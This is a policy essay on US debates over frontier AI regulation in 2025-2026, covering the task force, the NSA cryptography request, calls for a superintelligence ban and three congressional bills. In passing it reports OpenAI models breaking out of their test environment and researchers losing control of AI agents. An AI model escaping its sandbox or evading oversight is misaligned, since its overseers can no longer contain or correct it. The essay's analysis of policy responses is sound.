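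Because of this omission, a closed American model may still face a review of up to 30 days, while an equally capable Chinese open model faces none. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition" from China. Sacks had made that argument, and the framework followed it on open models. The catastrophic-risk camp had a separate reason to object, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. But most of the strongest open models were Chinese and beyond the reach of a voluntary American review. The framework would also not apply after release to an American company that publishes its weights.

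Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators criticized the administration on different grounds, writing that sudden and unexplained restrictions were pushing customers toward Chinese models. They asked which standards officials used, which agencies decided, and how a company could appeal. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Gioino that price was a larger cause of the shift. Companies want cheap models that their engineers can adapt. DoorDash, for example, planned to keep sensitive work with an American supplier and give routine analysis to Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that the unpredictable restrictions made things worse, but noted that Chinese officials were also debating whether to withhold their best models from foreigners.

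The administration remained divided after the framework. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, American officials urged other governments not to create new bodies to regulate AI. But some of their colleagues in Washington were discussing an AI version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers, and a replacement for the diffusion rule, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. Sacks told the ministers by video that he opposed a new regulator because a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI. The Commerce Department and Kratsios's office were also competing for influence, a claim the White House dismissed as "fake news".

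### The Super Intelligence Force

Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Trump formalized the work on October 4 by announcing the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. A week earlier, he had hosted the heads of the leading companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

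Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson lead the task force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Besides Vance, Bessent and Emil Michael, its members include Sacks, Hegseth and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump had given members of all three White House factions from May a single forum for their disagreements, which remained unresolved.

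The task force has to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in Trump's words, and consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, Fortune reported. It also has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The goal of keeping America's lead is the China-competition camp's. The report would let the catastrophic-risk camp make its case, though the announcement doesn't require members to recommend limits on companies.

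### What Trump said

Trump's remarks that autumn seemed to change with the audience. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he created the task force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

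The statements are more consistent than they first appear. The "hoax" was the idea of AI destroying humanity, the most extreme form of loss of control. The guardrails he accepted in November could be like those already in place, such as voluntary tests and an accord that the companies enforce themselves. He consistently rejected binding rules. His tone had moved toward the catastrophic-risk camp, but like the China-competition camp, he still judged guardrails by their effect on the US lead over China, as he had when he postponed the draft order in May.

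Trump generally opposes robust regulation, but his officials have been willing to intervene strongly in a single case. Their June export order was compulsory and took two models away from every customer in the world, a more forceful step than any of his remarks suggest.

### AI on the agenda with Xi

Trump visited Beijing in May, and that week Bessent announced the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. Republicans and Democrats in Congress urged caution. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the chip amendment of 2025, wrote to officials that AI was a "particularly difficult domain" because the United States had to win the race while dealing with serious security problems. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, did not want Nvidia's most advanced chips included in any deal.

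K3 had complicated the AI safety talks planned for Xi's September visit to the White House. As Hall noted in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, popular open models were exposing the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. An agreement on open models would have been more useful against misuse than the hotline the administration began to pursue that month. It would also have been much harder to get, since Chinese companies win foreign users by publishing such models.

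Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already requires a security assessment and registration before a company may offer a generative AI service to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. They conclude that Americans who oppose regulation because they think China won't regulate are mistaken about China. China's example supports their view that review can coexist with fast development. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because China's rules also control political content, and a registered model such as K3 can still have weak safeguards against hacking.

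Bessent's position shows how the talks limited other policies. He threatened Chinese labs with sanctions more openly than any other official, but he was also in charge of trade relations with their government. The disclosure plan his department was discussing in November would put pressure on Chinese models without a formal measure against any Chinese company.

### The NSA and the codebreakers

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and military secrets. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to a summary of the story on the news site Digg. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

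OpenAI and Anthropic responded on December 5 with a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

In a reversal of the usual positions, a security agency wanted American companies to stop a line of research, and the companies offered precautions instead. One of them had called for slower AI development in September. Both of the agency's jobs give it a reason to ask, since it protects American codes, which a published attack could endanger, and breaks foreign ones. Fear of misuse and fear of China both support keeping such attacks secret, because a criminal and a foreign intelligence service would use the same attack.

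They divide over whether a pause would work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If Chinese developers are three to nine months behind, their models may find the same weaknesses during 2027. A pause would then help only if defenders used the time to replace vulnerable codes, which they could do faster if someone told them which ones to replace.

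## 2025 to 2026: former officials and legislators who want limits on frontier AI

In October 2025, Mike Mullen and Susan Rice signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, and Rice was Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be a much larger halt than the one the NSA requested fourteen months later, when it asked two companies to pause their cryptography research.

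The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and published comments from many signers with it, but none from Mullen or Rice. Their signatures are therefore evidence of support only for the statement's 30 words, which do not mention China. The statement also does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, how much public support is enough, or how Washington would stop a foreign developer.

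Two other signers with security backgrounds did comment. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the NSC, wrote that AGI "must not be unleashed" until developers know it cannot escape human control. He also objected to describing the debate as a fight between doomers and optimists. Mark Beall, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, warned about superintelligence "without proper safeguards". That warning supports safeguards as much as a ban.

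### A ban, a slower pace and mandatory tests

Proposals to limit AI would have very different effects, though opponents and supporters often talk about them all as one demand to stop. Suppose that in 2027 an American company wants to let its AI system design a much stronger successor with little human help. If the aim was superintelligence, the October statement would forbid the project, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the current model. Someone who wants a slower pace would let the company continue but might cap its computing power or require people to direct the research. Someone who wants mandatory testing would let it go ahead at full speed unless testers found a serious danger.

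| Aim | What happens if nobody has proved anything either way | Who has backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban until conditions are met | Nobody may build superintelligence; other AI continues | Mullen, Rice, Wolfsthal, Steve Bannon |
| Slower pace | Development continues within limits on speed or automation | Dario Amodei; sponsors of the SAFE AI Act |
| Mandatory testing or audits | Development and release continue | Ben Buchanan and Dean Ball; sponsors of the FRONTIER Act |

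The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the October statement, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the prohibition covers only one kind of system and would end once its conditions were met. But nobody can meet those conditions yet, so for now it would work as a ban.

Mandatory testing can cause delays too. A company whose model fails has to fix or withhold it, and under a licensing system even a harmless model has to wait for approval. Supporters who promise testing "without delay" assume that most models will pass quickly.

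### Former officials who also want to go faster

Beall (2025) describes two races in his May talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. One is with China, for economic and military supremacy. The other is to build AGI, which he sees as a contest between people and their own creations. He wants the United States to dominate the contest with China "without triggering disaster" in the race to AGI.

Much of his program would appeal to China hawks. He wants the Pentagon to adopt AI tools in months instead of years, and the United States to sell its AI to more countries through agreements like the one with the United Arab Emirates. He would stop American cloud companies from renting restricted chips to Chinese researchers, and would ban developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. But he also wants to spend as much on making AI do what people intend as the country spent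 on the Manhattan Project, and to run classified tests for loss of control. He wants a "grand bargain" with Beijing in the form of an AGI treaty, because he thinks the race to AGI "cannot be won with China—only survived". If AGI threatened the constitutional order, he would consider nationalising AI companies.

The weakness in this plan is that the same companies, chips and models are in both races. Pentagon contracts help pay for the next generation of models, and Beijing might find it hard to see an offer of restraint in a program of missile defences and tighter chip controls. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, answer that the Cold War superpowers competed for nuclear dominance for decades while signing arms control treaties and setting up hotlines. Brundage and Werner would have each country check the other's promises by tracking its use of computing power,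 which is easier to observe than software. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. But a nuclear test shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, whereas a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one running a search engine, so inspectors would need far more access.

Buchanan and Ball, who advised Biden and Trump respectively, asked for less. In May 2026 they wrote in the New York Times that catastrophic risk from AI should unite left and right. They recommended tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). They said they "disagree on plenty", and Ball had earlier called the military case for the chip controls a "nice lie". As with the original chip rules in 2022, people could support the same policy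 for different reasons. On audits, Buchanan and Ball went further than either president they had served. Biden had required companies to report their own test results, and Trump's June order, a month after the article, left testing voluntary.

Christine Wormuth, who was Biden's Army secretary, argues that companies selling DNA should be legally required to screen orders for dangerous sequences, because voluntary screening leaves gaps. She thinks this would not slow scientific progress. Her proposal is the easiest of these to reconcile with the race against China, because it restricts DNA buyers rather than AI developers.

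### Danzig on the urgency of cyber defence

Richard Danzig, who warned in 2018 that the security establishment would lose control of what it creates, now mostly urges the Pentagon to hurry. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, he discusses his paper on AI and cybersecurity, subtitled *The Fierce Urgency of Now*. He argues that AI automates both the repair of software and attacks on it, and that whoever moves first gains a "significant but perishable" advantage, whether repair or attack proves stronger in the long run. A country that moves first can fix its own systems before anyone attacks them and plant weaknesses in a rival's software as a deterrent.

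Danzig doubts that AGI will arrive as a single event. He calls AI "spiky" because it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He thinks officials use the prospect of AGI as an excuse to put off work they could do now. When he tried to get troops vaccinated against anthrax in the 1990s, some Joint Staff officers preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat, which the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them was a fantasy.

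Mythos proved Danzig right about the urgency nine months after the interview. His advice on defence fits his earlier warning, because repaired software is less vulnerable to both accidents and attacks. His advice about planting weaknesses fits less well, because hidden code inside a rival's networks is the kind of complex, untestable interaction he had expected to go wrong.

Danzig also complained that AI companies worry about biological attacks and about users who get around safeguards, but "don't really focus on national security". Others who want limits on AI would count those risks as national security concerns. So although Danzig gave the catastrophic-risk camp its first prominent argument, his later work supports neither a ban nor a slower pace of development.

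Teddy Collins, who co-hosted the interview and helped write Biden's 2024 memorandum, recalled often hearing defence and intelligence officials say that they fully understood AI's importance and then predict that it would speed up some particular process by 30 percent. These officials are in neither camp, because they expect too little from AI to see it as either a decisive weapon or a catastrophe.

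### The alliance with the populist right

Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the October statement alongside Rice and Mullen. The organisers were trying to appeal to Trump's movement while his staff were removing limits on AI, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS that the aim was to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the government stepped in. His institute had organised a 2023 letter asking companies to pause for six months, but no major company did. Appealing to Trump's voters was a way to reach the government, the one institution that could make companies pause.

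*Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the groups on the right that were competing for Trump's attention that January. Populists wanted to protect jobs, a pro-family group wanted to protect children and human dignity, and a national security group feared that technology companies were helping China. Tim Estes, the founder of a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, said these three had allied against the "tech accelerationist crowd" and represented at least 80 percent of Trump's base, though he cited no poll for that number.

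They distrust the technology companies, which Bannon calls "Broligarchs", and dislike selling Nvidia's chips to China. They also want states to be able to regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri both objected. AI-risk groups also defended state laws, because states had passed safety rules and Congress had not.

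The allies disagree about what limits are for. Bannon worries that AI is taking entry-level jobs from people in their twenties. Joe Allen, a writer on the populist right, wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of AI companies, whereas Beall wants the armed forces to use those companies' products much sooner. Hawley has proposed banning trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI, which leaves little room for the bargain Beall wants. Many people who fear AI itself would accept a federal law that overrode state laws if it were strict enough, but populists such as Bannon are unlikely to.

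Trump-aligned security specialists are another possible partner. America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* calls for keeping advanced AI from adversaries and preparing for AI-enabled threats. It also recommends ways to track and "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects. Disabling projects resembles the sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expected both the United States and China to be vulnerable to it. Yusuf Mahmood, the institute's AI policy director, told Mitchell that he wants companies to be accountable without so much regulation that "we lose to China".

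So far the alliance has been better at blocking laws than passing them. Late in 2025 Republicans tried to put a Trump-backed ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill and then dropped it, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports. Populists, Democrats and safety groups could all oppose the ban for their own reasons, but to pass a law they would have to agree on what it should do.

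### Polls and signatures

The Future of Life Institute released a national poll with its October statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 percent would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Almost three quarters backed strong regulation, and 5 percent favored unregulated development. The institute commissioned the poll to support its campaign and also gives money to Transformer's publisher, but the margins are wide enough that different wording would probably not have reversed the results. In May 2026 Axios cited a University of Pennsylvania poll in which only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade.

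Polls of the public do not measure opinion among security professionals, who know more about China and may have more to lose from falling behind. The October signatures do not measure it either, because the signers chose themselves and those with security experience had left government. Serving officials rarely sign public letters against their president's policy. Mullen's signature shows that someone with the highest military experience can hold this view, but not how many officers share it. The same caution applies to claims that the security community wants to race. Testing either claim would require a survey that samples the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the think tanks, and asks separately about a ban, a slower pace and mandatory tests.

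Beall's impression was that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI might come soon or did not believe it. He said others, in Congress and in both the Biden and Trump administrations, had told him it was too late to stop the race. If he is right, officials' support for restraint may depend less on how they rank the dangers than on whether they think restraint is possible.

### The case against limits

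David Sacks argues that limits would help China catch up, and he questions the motives of companies that ask for them. A week before the October statement, he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had also recently dismissed the idea of existential risk.

The argument about China is strongest against a ban that applies only to American companies. Such a ban would end the American effort while Chinese developers continued, and the statement's signers did not explain how to prevent that. The argument's strength against slowing development depends on how long the American lead is, and it is weakest against short tests like those in the June order.

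Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that only the American lead made a safety protocol with Beijing possible. On that view, anything that shortens the lead also weakens Washington's negotiators. Brundage and Werner had already drawn the opposite lesson from the lead. They think export controls only postpone powerful Chinese AI, so the best time to make a deal is before Beijing mobilises its industry behind AI. Bessent's view assumes that the weaker side is more willing to accept limits, but a government that is behind might instead suspect that a deal would keep it there.

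The industry's objections are often about details. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a trade association, accepts that adversaries should not get America's most advanced technology, but as Congress considered new chip proposals for the defence bill, she argued that the challenge was "not whether to act but how to do so effectively". Some investors oppose rules more directly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a $100 million political fund that campaigns against strict AI safeguards. The fund's main targets included Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written New York's AI safety law.

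The writer Garrison Lovely answers the accusation that safety warnings serve the companies by arguing that profit drives the race itself. AI Frontiers published an excerpt from his book in October 2026 as *The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable. It's Just Profitable.* Both accusations may be true, of different companies or of the same one. Anthropic might gain from rules that burden smaller rivals and still be right about the danger, and Nvidia would earn a lot from sales to China even if there were good reasons to allow them.

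### Requests from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. By the time Rep. Whitesides's office described it, more than 1,300 people had signed, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. The tools would make it possible to slow down, but signing did not commit anyone to do so.

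Amodei went further that autumn and called for a slower pace, though he rejects a halt. In early December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards that would keep people in control as superintelligence approaches, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Members of Congress responded to *Pacing the Frontier* with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do the research that produces their successors. Officials would then know when the pace of AI development was becoming dangerous, but the act would not give them the power to change it.

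### Congress before December

In his May 2026 letter to officials, Senator Jim Banks called beating China and handling AI's security problems a "dual mandate". He wanted the problems handled "along the way", which puts the race with China first, as many legislators who want safeguards do. Others, including Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, start from AI's dangers. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) describes researchers losing control of AI agents as science fiction coming to life. Schiff wanted independent monitors inside every AI company.

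In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state ones. LawAI reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Their first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits by private organisations that CAISI licensed. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called its override of state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

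Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which set three levels of duty. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need annual audits. The top level, for those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would cover about five companies, and each would have to hire a licensed verifier for continuous checks. Counting spending closed a gap in the earlier draft, which would have exempted a rich laboratory with no sales.

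*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation per day. A company that broke one rule for a year could therefore owe $365 million, about 7 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the top level.

The private verifiers were the most original part of the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the idea, traces it to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In their scheme, the government sets the goals and private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Developers would avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, and the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a biased one. But a developer might also prefer a lenient verifier, and the department would have to notice the leniency before it could act.

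Committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders that week for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the deadlock to a lack of consensus and to Trump's opposition to regulation.

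Legislators also wrote narrower bills in response to particular incidents. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep the model's weights and activity records for investigators. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, published by Lieu's office, lists support from AI-risk groups including ControlAI, the AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organised the 2025 letter against chip sales.

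### Three bills in December 2026

By December 4, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

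| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model needs before release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Power to limit the pace of development | None described | None described | CAISI could limit growth in abilities or in resources |
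| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Support | Democratic; Obernolte not formally a sponsor | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them, which matters because a model that helps design its successor may never reach the public. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as the power to ban fully automated AI development, which makes the bill the only one of the three to address loss of control by regulating the pace of AI development. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

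Its main weakness is that most of it would take effect only 18 months after becoming law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face most of the rules until July 2028. The delay is twice the longest usual estimate of the American lead, so Chinese developers might catch up with today's strongest American models long before the rules applied to those models' successors.

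Leaving state laws in force was a major change. Obernolte had made overriding them his main condition, and he had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan was still talking to him. Maloy, by contrast, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving "room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Keeping state laws therefore seems to have lost one Republican sponsor and made it easier to gain another.

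Industry has its own reason to want a law. LawAI argues that Congress should replace improvised controls, like those on Anthropic in June, with a process that gives companies a fair hearing. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Sacks, who opposes a new regulator, would presumably rather end the improvised controls than make them permanent.

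Trump's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If they comply, a version of the audits that Ball and Buchanan proposed will be in place before Congress has voted on any of the three bills. But the audits would depend on the president's wishes and could end if he changed his mind.

None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027, when Democrats take control. Trump could still veto them. The two parties still find it easier to agree on chips. In the first week of December, members of both parties angrily questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.
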